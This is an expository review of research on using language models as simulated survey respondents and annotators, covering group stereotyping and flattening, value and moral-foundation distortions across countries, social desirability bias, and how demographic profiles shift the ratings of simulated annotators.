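Suppose 50% of the public and 30% of Republicans support a policy, while the simulation gives 56% and 46%. The simulation overstates Republican support by 16 points. Six of those points come from overstating support among the public as a whole, and the other 10 come from placing Republicans 10 points below the average instead of 20. A pollster could correct the 6 points with a small survey of the general public, but correcting the other 10 would require interviews with Republicans.

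### Groups that look too uniform

Simulations can also make a group's answers less varied than they really are, which is called flattening. On yes/no questions, this happens whenever a simulation makes the answers more one-sided than they really are, because answers vary less as a group gets closer to unanimous. Near-universal answers like those in the Pew study therefore misstate the group's average and also flatten its variety.

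On rating scales, researchers can separate the two by comparing the spread of answers within each group as well as the average. A comparison of the whole population would not be enough, because exaggerated gaps between groups can make up for lost variety within them. In the earlier example of a country with two equally large groups, support was 70% and 30% in reality and 90% and 10% in the simulation. The total variance is 0.25 in both cases, but less than half of the variance within the groups remains in the simulation:

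| | Within groups | Between groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Simulated people | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2025), Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson compared answers from four models, including GPT-4, with answers from 3,200 people, covering 16 demographic identities. The models' answers for a group varied less than its members' answers, a problem called flattening. The researchers also tested for misportrayal, in which a model describes a group as outsiders see it, by asking people to answer as themselves and as members of groups they did not belong to. For several identities, the models' answers resembled the outsiders' imitations more than the members' own answers.

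Comparing simulated answers with those of the general public can miss this kind of error. Suppose most people believe that blind people feel sad about their blindness, and the simulated blind respondents express that sadness. Sighted reviewers may find the answers convincing, although few blind people would give them. The human reference sample for a group therefore has to consist of its members.

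Detailed information about each person doesn't necessarily restore the variety. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* lists five distortions, including stereotyping and insufficient individuation, which means that the twins differ too little from one another. The other three are better representation of some people than others, ideological bias, and answers that are too rational. Simulations can also omit a kind of respondent. In Verasight's first test, about 3% of people answered "don't know", but the models almost never did. If people in one group choose that answer more often, omitting it changes that group's results the most.

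### People who belong to several groups

Companies often suggest that simulated respondents could stand in for people who are hard to find, such as Black Republicans. Shor and colleagues write that accuracy "deteriorates substantially" for such groups. Their detailed results, which come from the obsolete GPT-3.5, are more mixed:

| Group | Real respondents | Average error (percentage points) | Questions with the correct majority |
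|---|---|---|---|
| White Democrats | 4,652 | 16.5 | 90% |
| Black Democrats | 1,682 | 20.8 | 90% |
| White independents | 3,803 | 16.5 | 67% |
| Black independents | 514 | 18.9 | 83% |
| White Republicans | 4,156 | 29.0 | 83% |
| Black Republicans | 121 | 26.9 | 50% |

The average error was slightly smaller for Black Republicans than for White Republicans, but the simulation matched the majority view of Black Republicans on only 15 of the 30 questions, compared with 25 for White Republicans. This can happen if Black Republicans are more evenly divided, since a 20-point underestimate reverses the majority when real support is 60% but not when it is 80%. With only 121 real respondents, some of the narrow majorities may also have fallen on the wrong side by chance.

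The averages in the table don't show whether the combination itself causes an error, because they ignore the direction of each error. With directions included, researchers can calculate

error specific to the combination = (Black Republicans − White Republicans) − (Black Democrats − White Democrats)

where each term is the simulated support minus the real support. Suppose simulated support for a policy is 30 points too low among Black Republicans, 20 too low among White Republicans, and 5 too high among both Black and White Democrats. The result is (−30 + 20) − (5 − 5) = −10. The simulation underestimates Black Republicans' support by 10 points more than its errors for race and party would lead one to expect. Testing for this requires enough real people in all four groups, which defeats the purpose of simulating a group because it is hard to reach.

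Shor and colleagues also found that the order of a persona's attributes affects the results. They gave GPT-3.5 the same information about 200 respondents in 100 random orders. On 13 of the 30 questions, overall support in the highest and lowest runs differed by at least 10 points. Support for allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41%.

These ranges describe the most extreme of 100 runs. For a typical question, the standard deviation across runs was about 2 points, so two randomly chosen orders would usually give similar results. Some of the variation might not come from the order at all, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Repeated runs with a fixed order would show how much the reordering adds. The published figures combine all 200 respondents, so they don't show whether the order matters more for people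 with unusual combinations of attributes.

### Possible causes

The best-supported explanation is that models rely on stereotyped associations. Shor and colleagues ran the same regressions on real and simulated answers. The models relied heavily on party across all the issues, and there was much less evidence that they used other characteristics accurately. This would explain why simulated answers differ too much between parties and too little within them.

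Removing party from the persona is not a good solution, because Bisbee and colleagues found that ChatGPT did worse without party and ideology, as Shor and colleagues note. Party is useful information that the models overuse. The earlier finding by Lutz and colleagues that names and interview formats reduce stereotyping also points to overuse, because only the description changes while the model and the group stay the same.

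The training data may explain where the stereotypes come from. Online text seldom states its writer's age, race or income, so a model has few examples of writing identified as coming from members of a group. Text that mentions a group may come from its members or from outsiders, and training does not separate the two. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson predicted misportrayal for this reason before they tested for it. They also argued that training rewards a model for producing likely text, which favours a group's most common views over its variety. Their results fit both arguments, but the studies did not change the training data, so they can't prove the cause. For the same reason, they can't prove that models do worse on poorer and less educated people because such people write less of the text online.

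Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers human raters prefer, may also distort simulated survey answers. Santurkar and colleagues found that the opinions of models without this training were closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate views, while OpenAI's tuned models were closer to liberal, educated and affluent people. One tuned model also put almost all of its probability on a single answer to many questions, an extreme form of flattening.

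This is good evidence about a model's own answers but weaker evidence about its personas. If the model's liberal views carried over to its personas, simulated Republicans should be too liberal, and the simulated parties should usually be too close together. Shor and colleagues found the parties too far apart in nearly every model, and Bisbee and colleagues found simulated Republicans too extreme. Stereotypes therefore explain the errors for Republicans better than a liberal default does. A liberal default may still affect results for the whole public, since even the best model in Verasight's first test overstated disapproval of Trump. Researchers could isolate the effect of tuning by giving identical personas to the tuned and untuned versions of one model and comparing the errors for each group.

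## Which values are distorted, and in which countries

A simulation's errors also depend on the value being asked about and the simulated person's country. Most of the evidence comes from Schwartz's questionnaires, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and international surveys. Researchers do not seem to have run invariance or DIF tests on these simulations, so a wrong score may reflect an error in the value itself or in a few items.

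### Schwartz's values

Across societies, people tend to rate benevolence highest and power lowest. In *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, Naama Rozen and colleagues gave six models a 57-item Schwartz questionnaire 300 times with each of five prompts. For many combinations of model and prompt, the models' ranking of 19 values correlated above 0.8 with the human ranking. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that always gave the most socially approved answer would also rank benevolence first and power last.

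Reproducing Schwartz's circle is harder. Rozen and colleagues calculated how strongly the values correlated across the simulated people and drew a map on which correlated values lie close together. They then rotated this map to fit the human one and measured the remaining distance. A distance of 0 is a perfect match, and a distance near 1 means almost no resemblance. The table shows the results when the models' answers included some randomness.

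| Model | No persona | Name only | Age, gender, job and hobby | Short invented biography | One stated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

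Prompts that stated a value, such as obeying all rules and laws, worked well for every model. Demographic prompts, which most silicon samples use, worked well for some models and badly for others.

Stating a value raised the model's score on that value most, raised the scores of its neighbours on the circle and lowered those of its opposites, roughly following a sine curve. This is enough to produce the circle. If each persona's score on a value is the cosine of that value's angle from the stated one, and the stated values are spread evenly around the circle, then

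correlation between two values = cosine of the angle between them

Neighbouring values then correlate strongly, and opposite values correlate at −1, so the models' answers contain information about which values go together. But the researchers supplied the mix of values in the simulated population, so the test can't show whether a model would produce the right mix on its own. The correlations may also be too strong, since random error alone keeps human correlations from getting close to −1.

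*Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026) extended this method to seven open models, telling each one that it greatly valued one of ten things, such as power or tradition. The paper describes the match with the human value structure as a correlation of around 0.8, but the measure is 1 minus the remaining distance between the maps. Because it rescales the maps to fit each other, it is a poor check on whether the correlations are too strong. Newer models did not score higher. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B averaged 0.77, while the older Mixtral 8x7B averaged 0.87.

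Yehudai and colleagues cite research finding that up to 53% of people have no single dominant value. When they used the model without a stated value to represent these people, the average match rose from 0.79 to 0.83. They also tested whether simulated people's values predicted behaviour, such as giving to charity, as values do among real people. The links between values and behaviour correlated at 0.59 with the human pattern when the prompt stated a value, but at only 0.42 when it contained a completed values questionnaire.

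*Beyond words* (Chulvi, Ángel Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) used 7,290 GPT-4o personas that combined gender, life stage, education, income, cultural background and personality, but did not state any values. According to *Beyond Words*, a blog post about the study by the company Symanto, the personas reproduced seven of nine expected compatibilities between values, but only seven of twelve expected conflicts. A missing conflict means that simulated people do not trade off two values that real people do. The missing conflicts involved social change and minority worldviews, which Chulvi and colleagues interpret as a bias towards the mainstream.

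The personas' answers varied with gender but almost not at all with cultural background. Women and non-binary personas were more closely tied to benevolence and universalism. Chulvi and colleagues call this benevolent sexism, but whether it is an error depends on how large the difference is among real people.

The personas did better on psychological needs. They reproduced the structure of a 24-item scale of autonomy, competence and relatedness. Their answers to items the team had added about two other needs, excitement and transcendence, also had a clear structure. GPT-4o could not have memorised results for the new scale, so the structure probably came from the wording of the items. The fit was almost perfect (CFI of .998), perhaps partly because the answers were too consistent.

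*Value Portrait* reports that 44 models without personas gave more weight to benevolence, security and self-direction than to tradition, power and achievement. This profile is not simply progressive or conservative, because security and self-direction lie on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle of values.

### Moral foundations

The clearest evidence of a liberal lean comes from models answering without personas. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) asked 21 models to rate 116 short scenes from "not at all wrong" to "extremely wrong". For example, a student copies a classmate's exam answers (a fairness violation), or an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year (a loyalty violation). On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than a representative sample of Americans did, and violations of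 loyalty, authority and sanctity (also called purity) more leniently, with the largest gap for loyalty.

Within most companies' product lines, more capable models were further from the human average, though the newest models Kirgis tested, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now old. The human ratings come from a study published in 2015, so some of the gap may reflect changes in American opinion since then.

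It is less clear what happens when a model impersonates a conservative. Münker (2025), in *Political Bias in LLMs*, told open models that they were "politically and ethically" liberal, moderate or conservative, and gave them the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire. The mean squared error was 0.67 for liberals and 0.97 for conservatives, or typical errors of about 0.8 and 1.0 steps on a six-step scale. Münker interprets the larger error for conservatives as a left-leaning bias, but squared errors don't show whether the simulated conservatives cared too much or too little about authority, for example. The example prompt lists answers from 0 to 5 but includes an instruction to reply with a number from 1 to 5, which may have discouraged the answer "strongly disagree".

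Tests without personas provide little evidence about how much simulated people's answers vary. In *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research*, Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 the MFQ-2, a newer version of the questionnaire, 1,000 times. The variance of its answers was 43 to 121 times smaller than among people from 19 populations, so the standard deviation was about 7 to 11 times smaller. As Abdurahman and colleagues point out, this is like asking one person the same questions repeatedly. The correlations among foundations also differed from those of 3,902 people, but this is weak evidence about simulated populations for the same reason.

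Kirgis found that models lean towards liberal values, while Chulvi and colleagues found that GPT-4o under-represented social change. These results are compatible because Kirgis measured how severely models judge acts, and Chulvi and colleagues measured which values their personas traded off. The direction of bias depends on the comparison group too. Abdurahman and colleagues found that ChatGPT scored lower on right-wing authoritarianism than men, White people and young adults did, but higher than self-described liberals.

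Results can also depend on the test and the language. Kirgis cites a 2024 study by Nunes and colleagues, which found that models' answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks about abstract principles, were inconsistent with their judgments of scenes like those above. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports that the same models placed unusually high weight on sanctity when answering in Hindi and scored fairly high on all five foundations in Chinese. A finding that "language models undervalue loyalty" therefore applies only to the questionnaire, language and model versions tested.

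### What a country's name adds

In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Chuyao Wang tested which parts of a persona help a model reproduce differences between countries. Wang used small models from Alibaba and Meta to simulate 685 people from each of 30 countries in the European Social Survey. The main tests used Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. For each of 42 questions, Wang correlated the simulated country averages with the real ones. A correlation of 1 would mean the countries were in the right order and correctly spaced relative to each other.

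| Information in the persona | Median correlation of country averages |
|---|---|
| Gender, age and birth year | −0.03 |
| Gender, age, birth year and country | 0.52 |
| Country only | 0.52 |
| Full profile of 20 facts, including country | 0.44 |

Nearly all of the improvement in the averages' accuracy came from including the country's name. Replacing it with another country's name made the averages less accurate than leaving it out, so the model was responding to the particular country named.

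Correlations were close to 0.80 for trust in the police, parliament and the legal system, but negative for several questions on income, health and safety. The lowest, −0.82, was for whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, where the simulation ordered the countries quite accurately but backwards. This question has a reversed scale, on which a higher number means less support, and the prompt gave only the range of numbers. In an experiment with 22 questions, Wang added words for the two ends of the scale. Adding the country's name generally made results worse on reversed questions when the prompt gave only numbers, but it improved results on eight of the ten reversed questions in the main analysis once the words were included.

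The simulations also reproduced the order of countries much more accurately than the size of the differences between them. Simulated country averages varied only 22 to 28% as much as the real ones, and each country's simulated answers were too high on average, by 0.36 scale points in Finland and 1.40 in Bulgaria. Using the average of neighbouring countries gave more accurate levels than the simulations on 41 of the 42 questions. This method requires survey data from the neighbours, which usually exist in Europe.

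A country's name matters less when the persona also states the person's values. Suchecki and Florès included answers to Schwartz's values questionnaire in their personas. These answers accounted for more than half of the predictable variation in the attitudes Gemini simulated and about 70% in those GPT-5-mini simulated. The share was about a third among real people, for whom country mattered more. A simulation can rely too much on nationality when the persona contains only demographics, and too little when it includes values.

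### Countries pulled towards the same point

The Inglehart–Welzel map uses World Values Survey answers to place countries on two dimensions, one from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival values, which stress security, to self-expression values. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) covers nine countries chosen from the edges of the map, including Ghana, Jordan, Japan and Sweden, plus the United Kingdom. When Google's Gemma 4 31B answered as a typical human, its answers placed it among the Catholic countries of Europe. Asking it to answer as the average person from a particular country moved its answers towards that country's position, but not far enough.

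The direction of the error therefore depends on the country. If a prompt moves the answers only a fraction s of the way from the model's default position to the real one,

error = (1 − s) × (default position − real position)

If s is 0.6, a country two units more traditional than the default will look 0.8 units too secular, and a country one unit more secular than the default will look 0.4 units too traditional. The simulation shrinks the difference between the two countries from 3 units to 1.8.

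Abels and colleagues also measured twelve models' errors on other survey questions. Prompts that named only the country worked fairly well for the United Kingdom but significantly worse for countries that are probably rare in the training data, such as Ghana. Larger models had no clear advantage with these prompts. The simulated people within each country were also too alike. Personas based on real people's values reduced both problems.

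*Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (Münker, 2025) found similar shrinkage on some moral foundations. On the MFQ-2, people in 19 countries differed most on authority, loyalty and purity. Llama 3.1 8B showed little difference between countries on authority and loyalty, and its answers did not reach the human extremes. But not every model had this problem. Naming the country significantly changed Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to 34 of the 36 items, compared with only two for Mistral 7B. However, even trivial differences between countries can be statistically significant here, because repeated runs of one model vary so little.

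Japan had the worst average match in Münker's study. The size of its error is hard to interpret because Münker reports an average difference of 4.335 for one model, which exceeds the maximum possible difference of 4 on the study's 1-to-5 scale. Suchecki and Florès cite a broader 2026 study of economic preferences and culture by Chen and colleagues, which matched simulations to 67,201 people in 74 countries. The models reproduced most differences between demographic groups but only about half of the cultural dimensions.

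*AI as Respondent* (Peng, Aassve and Cavalli, 2026) tested whether language models weigh several family ideals at once as people do. It used studies in which 5,186 people in China and 5,906 in the United States rated descriptions of families that differed in income, communication, respect in the community and other features. Five models rated the same descriptions, using personas based on the real participants. The models generally got the direction and order of the effects right, but gave too much weight to harmony and respect and did not reproduce the differences between men and women. Their ratings also varied less, with a variance of 1.1 to 2.1 compared with 2.4 to 2.6 among people. Such a simulation would correctly show that people prefer families who communicate well, but would overstate how much they agree about it.

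### Socially desirable answers

One possible reason for the excess weight on care and harmony is social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that others would approve of. People have this bias too, so the human reference sample already contains some of it. This bias makes a simulation inaccurate only if it is stronger or weaker in the simulation than in people.

In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues describe testing for social desirability bias in 2023 with a 100-item personality questionnaire. They varied the number of questions in each prompt from 1 to 20 and started a new chat each time. GPT-4's answers were more extraverted, open, conscientious and agreeable, and less neurotic, when a prompt had 20 questions than when it had one. The average shift was 0.82 points on a five-point scale, or 1.20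 human standard deviations.

Salecha and colleagues argue that the model recognises a personality test more easily when it sees more questions. Given five questions, GPT-4 could tell that they came from a personality survey more than 90% of the time, and telling it about the test had roughly the same effect as showing it five questions. Reversing the wording of all items cut the shift by about half, so a tendency to agree with statements can't fully explain the shift.

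The experiment compared each model with itself and did not use personas, so the 1.20 standard deviations does not measure a simulation's error. The bias is still a practical problem, because researchers who want to test the relations among items must show them to the model together, which is the condition that produced the bias. They can check for it by also asking each item separately and comparing the averages.

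Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, compared simulated answers with those of real people. They gave three models 5,441 profiles drawn from the 2020 American National Election Studies and asked about topics such as refugees, gun regulation and health insurance. For each question with a socially approved side, they calculated

desirability gap = (simulated average − human average) / range of the scale

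where higher scores are closer to the approved answer. For questions with unordered options, the gap is the difference in the share choosing the approved one. The average gap over nine questions was 0.22 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.12 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.19 for GPT-4.1-mini. The gap was negative in only five of the 27 combinations of model and question. One of these was gay marriage, which the larger Llama supported less often than people did.

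On all nine questions, the approved answer was also the more left-leaning one, so a political lean could produce the same result. Two of the questions, on drug addiction and gender roles, divide left and right only weakly, yet five of the six gaps on them were positive. This suggests that a political lean does not fully explain the result, though two questions are weak evidence.

Rewording the questions had mixed effects. Asking what "this respondent" would think, instead of asking the model directly, reliably narrowed the gap for the smaller Llama and GPT-4.1-mini. Promising not to judge the answers widened GPT-4.1-mini's gap. Reversing the questions did not help on average, perhaps because it sometimes changed what they asked about. For example, a question about a man working while a woman stays at home became one about a couple sharing both jobs.

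Chapala and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from training models not to express prejudice, but they did not compare models with and without this training. Social desirability could explain the emphasis on care and harmony, but not the reversed country rankings, which came mainly from the answer scale.

### The evidence for each value

The table rates evidence more highly when several models show the same error and when the simulated respondents had personas.

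| Value dimension | Direction of distortion | Populations tested | Kind of test | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence compared with power | Order usually correct | 49 cultural groups | Ranking of average scores | Moderate, but socially approved answers would give the same order |
| Conflicts between Schwartz's values | Present when the prompt states a value, less reliable otherwise; some conflicts over social change missing | 49 cultural groups; GPT-4o personas compared with theory | Correlations among values | Moderate overall, weak for social change |
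| Care, fairness and liberty | Too strong without personas; unclear with them | American adults | Ratings of moral scenes | Moderate for models' own answers only |
| Loyalty, authority and purity | Too weak without personas; country differences too small in some models | American adults; 19 countries | Ratings of moral scenes; questionnaire averages | Moderate without personas, weak with them |
| Traditional or secular values, survival or self-expression | Pulled towards Catholic Europe | Ten countries | Position on the cultural map | Moderate |
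| Acceptance of gay people | Country order reversed when the scale has only numbers | 30 countries in the European Social Survey | Correlation of country averages | Strong for reversed scales as a cause, but only in two small models |
| Trust in institutions | Country order mostly correct | 30 countries in the European Social Survey | Correlation of country averages | Moderate, from small models |
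| Harmony and respect in families | Too important | China and the United States | Ratings of described families | Moderate |
| Equality and inclusion in public policy | Usually too close to the socially approved answer | American survey respondents | Distributions of answers | Moderate, but hard to separate from a left-leaning bias |

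## Simulated annotators and whose judgments they reproduce

Annotators also make value judgments when they rate a text as offensive, unsafe or polite. Offensiveness can't be settled by measurement, so someone rating a joke has to decide how much the wording, the intention and the possible hurt matter. Two careful raters can therefore disagree without either making a mistake.

Some of this disagreement is between members of a group and outsiders. In *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), 828 Americans rated 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Muslims, Black people and women. Each post had six raters, three of them from the group it was about. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders often saw harm that members did not, especially in posts about women, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people, but they tended to miss harm that members saw in posts about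 Asians. With three raters on each side, some of these disagreements are due to chance, but chance alone would not make outsiders harsher about some groups and more lenient about others, a pattern that averaging all six ratings would erase.

Human ratings can also fail an invariance test. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) reports that older and younger people's ratings of hate speech failed the strictest version of the test. An accurate simulation should reproduce this difference between age groups.

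### Strict raters and misjudged texts

The tests for questionnaires also work for ratings. Each text is an item, each rater is a respondent, and the trait is the rater's strictness, meaning how readily they call texts offensive. A DIF test checks whether real and simulated raters who are equally strict rate a particular text differently.

The table shows one group's average ratings of four comments, from 1 (not offensive) to 5 (very offensive), and two simulations of that group.

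| | Insult to a politician | Joke about a disaster | Swearing at a referee | Slur used by a member of the group it targets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real raters | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.75 |
| Simulation A | 3.9 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 3.15 |
| Simulation B | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 3.15 |

Both simulations are 0.4 steps too strict on average. Simulation A is too strict by that amount on every comment, so subtracting 0.4 from its ratings corrects them. Simulation B is too strict only on the slur, so the same subtraction would leave that rating 1.2 steps too high and make its other three ratings, which were correct, 0.4 too low. B rates the slur as the most offensive comment, but the group finds it the least offensive, so a filter trained on B's ratings would probably delete the group's own posts. Matching raters on the trait, as any DIF test does, would reveal B's error but not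 A's.

A statistical model can estimate both kinds of error at once:

log odds of the harsher of two neighbouring ratings = offensiveness of the text + strictness of the rater − threshold + the rater's error on this kind of text

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used a model of this form, called a many-facet Rasch model, to compare nine language models with human raters of hate speech. Raters answered ten questions about each comment, from whether it was respectful to whether it called for genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol estimated each comment's hatefulness from the human answers, then held that estimate fixed while fitting the Rasch model to the language models' answers. A "severe" rater in this paper is slow to flag a comment, while in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), a severe rater gives summaries low scores.

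All nine models flagged comments more readily than the median human. Across a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag less (r = 0.52 between capability and leniency). Strictness also depended on the prompt. Reversing the order of the questions almost halved GPT-OSS 120B's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers.

For 82 of the 126 combinations of model and targeted group, the model was significantly more or less likely to flag comments about the group than its overall strictness implied. Even at a lenient 10% significance threshold, chance would produce only about 13 such results. All nine models were more likely than their strictness implied to flag comments about Muslims, and most were less likely to flag comments about gay people. But these models had no personas, and the human scale came from annotators in general, so the models may be either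 closer to Muslim readers' judgments than the average annotator is or further from them. To test a simulated group, researchers would need to give the models personas and estimate the scale from that group's real raters.

### Whose ratings models match by default

Occhipinti and colleagues tested whether demographic prompts bring the judgments of 23 open-weight models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, closer to those of the groups named in the prompts. For comparison, 971 people made 43,402 judgments of 7,210 texts, although the paper's figures for the separate tasks add up to 47,740 judgments. They rated how intimate tweets were, how offensive Reddit comments were and how polite workplace emails were, each on a five-step scale. Each model gave a probability for every step, first without a profile and then with profiles that stated one or two of a rater's gender, age, race and education.

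To compare a model's distribution with a group's, Occhipinti and colleagues used the earth mover's distance, which is the share of ratings that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by how many steps they would move:

distance = |P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + |P₃ − Q₃| + |P₄ − Q₄|

similarity = 1 − distance / 4

P₁ is the share of the model's ratings at the lowest step, P₂ the share at the lowest two steps, and so on. Q₁ to Q₄ are the corresponding shares for the human group. A similarity of 1 means the two sets of shares match exactly.

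Men and women gave the comment about "pseudo-religious" politicians the same average rating, but the cumulative shares are 0, 0.5, 1 and 1 for the men and 0.5, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.75 for the women. The distance between them is therefore 1, and their similarity is only 0.75. For this comment, giving Llama 70B a description of a man raised its similarity to the men from 0.76 to 0.91, while a description of a woman raised its similarity to the women only from 0.64 to 0.67.

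When given no profile, the models generally matched White and college-educated raters best, and matched men and women about equally well. The average gap between the models' similarity to White raters and their similarity to Black raters was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. The smaller gap is equivalent to moving 19% of the ratings by one step.

These gaps arise partly because many texts had only one Black or Asian rater, and a single rating is harder to match than a spread of several. When Occhipinti and colleagues kept one randomly chosen rating per group for each text, the gaps shrank, and some reversed among the base models. All the tuned models still matched White raters better. The match with college-educated raters was less consistent. On offensiveness, 9 of the 12 tuned models were closest to people with at most a high school education.

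Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) report in *The Ghost Annotator* that four small models were least similar to young men from sub-Saharan Africa, although these men were the largest group of raters. In most comparisons, 21 to 22% of the 169 men were among the quarter of raters most similar to the model, rather than the expected 25%. This evidence is weak because a difference this small could easily be chance.

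### What demographic profiles change

On average, adding a profile did little for tuned models. Similarity rose for five, fell for five and stayed the same for two. But profiles moved the tuned models' judgments closer to those of White people, men, and people with a college degree or at most a high school education, and further from those of Black people, Asian people, women and people with graduate degrees. Occhipinti and colleagues describe this as helping majority groups and hurting minority groups, which is only roughly right, since people with graduate degrees are not generally disadvantaged.

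The losses were largest on offensiveness, where similarity fell by 0.074 for Black raters, 0.035 for Asian raters and for women, and 0.087 for Black women. On politeness, there was no loss for any minority group.

Similarity alone can't show whether a profile has the right effect. The next table shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much each group's actual offensiveness ratings differed from the average and how much the profile changed the tuned models' ratings.

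| Group | Real difference from the average | Change caused by the profile | Error in the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 | −0.008 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | +0.028 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | +0.013 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 | −0.010 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 | +0.036 |

The profile of a Black person changed the ratings in the right direction but by about 50% too much. The profile of a woman had the largest error, because it introduced a difference that barely exists among real raters.

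Yet similarity fell more for Black raters than for women. The models' overall strictness may explain part of this. Suppose a model's ratings are 0.10 too high for the average rater. Black raters' own ratings are 0.05 above average, so the model's ratings are only 0.05 too high for them. If a profile then raises the model's ratings by 0.05, the correct adjustment for the group, they become 0.10 too high and the match gets worse.

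The reverse happened with politeness. The models' average rating without a profile was 0.38, compared with 0.58 among people, so almost any increase brought the models closer to people's ratings. Asian raters found the emails slightly less polite than average (−0.027), but their profile raised the tuned models' ratings (+0.029). Only 5 of 11 profiles moved the politeness ratings in the same direction as the group's real difference from the average.

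Eleven of the models came in both a base and a tuned version, and comparing the two isolates the effect of instruction tuning. Profiles raised similarity for 10 of the 11 base models, by 0.014 on average, and for every group. Base models spread their probability widely over the five steps, which can inflate similarity, but the gain grew to 0.032 when Occhipinti and colleagues counted only each model's most likely answer. This is good evidence that tuning changes how models use a profile. Tuned models still had a similarity 0.077 higher without profiles, so the gains don't make base models the better choice.

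Larger tuned models matched people better overall (r = 0.85 with the logarithm of size), but size had almost no relation to how much a profile helped (r = 0.02). An interview format lowered the tuned models' similarity to all sixteen groups. Lutz and colleagues had found that interview formats improved simulated survey answers, so a format that works for surveys may not work for ratings.

### Estimating a group's average

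In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave models an easier task than answering as a woman, a man or a non-binary person. They asked models to estimate what percentage of each group would call a comment toxic. Human volunteers made the same estimates. The correct answers came from group members' ratings of 120 comments, with about 55 women, 54 men and 15 non-binary people rating each one.

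The error of such estimates has three parts:

average squared error = bias² + correlation × variance + (1 − correlation) × variance / k

Here k is the number of estimates in the average, and the correlation measures how much estimators share the same errors. Only the last part shrinks as k grows. Models have an advantage when k is small because a single person's estimate varies widely, while a model gives nearly the same answer every time.

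In the main comparison, three OpenAI models were more accurate than a single human volunteer for every group, even when the volunteer belonged to that group. The volunteers tended to underestimate how many people would find a comment toxic, and women were particularly inaccurate about men. A single model estimate for women was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings.

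That is a low standard. If 70% of women find a comment toxic, a single woman's yes or no has an average squared error of 0.21 (0.7 × 0.3) as an estimate of that share. Averaging four women's answers reduces the error to about 0.05, which a model that is always wrong by 23 percentage points would match. The average of fifty women's answers would typically be within about 6 points of the true share.

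The models' advantage was less reliable for narrower groups. Errors grew for all 16 models tested as the target narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women, and then to college-educated Black or Latino women. But several models did better on young men with little education than on young people in general.

Explicit reasoning sometimes made the estimates worse too. One comment contained the phrase "MEN ARE TRASH". Qwen3 32B reasoned that non-binary people were not the target and estimated that 42% would find it toxic, when the real figure was 89%. Amin and colleagues call this criterion drift, because the model applies a definition of toxicity instead of estimating how people would react.

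A model can estimate every group's average fairly well just by knowing which comments most people dislike. Amin and colleagues therefore also tested whether estimates captured the difference between two groups on each comment. Taking this difference removes any error common to both groups' estimates.

| Groups compared | Human volunteers (correlation with real differences) | Language models |
|---|---|---|
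| Men and women | 0.27 | Up to 0.34 |
| Men and non-binary people | 0.31 | 0.05 to 0.08 for three reasoning models; GPT-5.1 with less reasoning similar to people |
| Women and non-binary people | 0.08 | None clearly above zero |

The human figures are for volunteers estimating their own group's judgments. Women and non-binary people mostly agreed, so the last comparison had little difference to detect. In the second comparison, the volunteers did significantly better than the three reasoning models, but the p-values of 0.02 to 0.03 would not be significant after correcting for testing 19 models. The low correlations are also partly due to the small number of non-binary raters, which makes the real differences uncertain.

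In both this study and that of Occhipinti and colleagues, models were better at judging how a text strikes people in general than how groups differ. Amin and colleagues also tested only averages, so their results don't show whether models can estimate how ratings are distributed within a group.

### Past ratings and stated values

A person's own ratings predict their judgments better than demographics do. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) assembled the data that Occhipinti and colleagues later used, along with ratings of safety and sentiment. They trained Llama 3 8B to predict each rater's answers from the text alone, the text plus four demographic facts, or the text plus an ID number that let the model learn that rater's habits.

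When the model predicted known raters' answers to new texts, demographics helped a little and the raters' identification numbers helped much more. Adding demographics to the identification numbers brought no further gain. For new raters, neither demographics nor identification numbers meaningfully improved predictions over the text alone.

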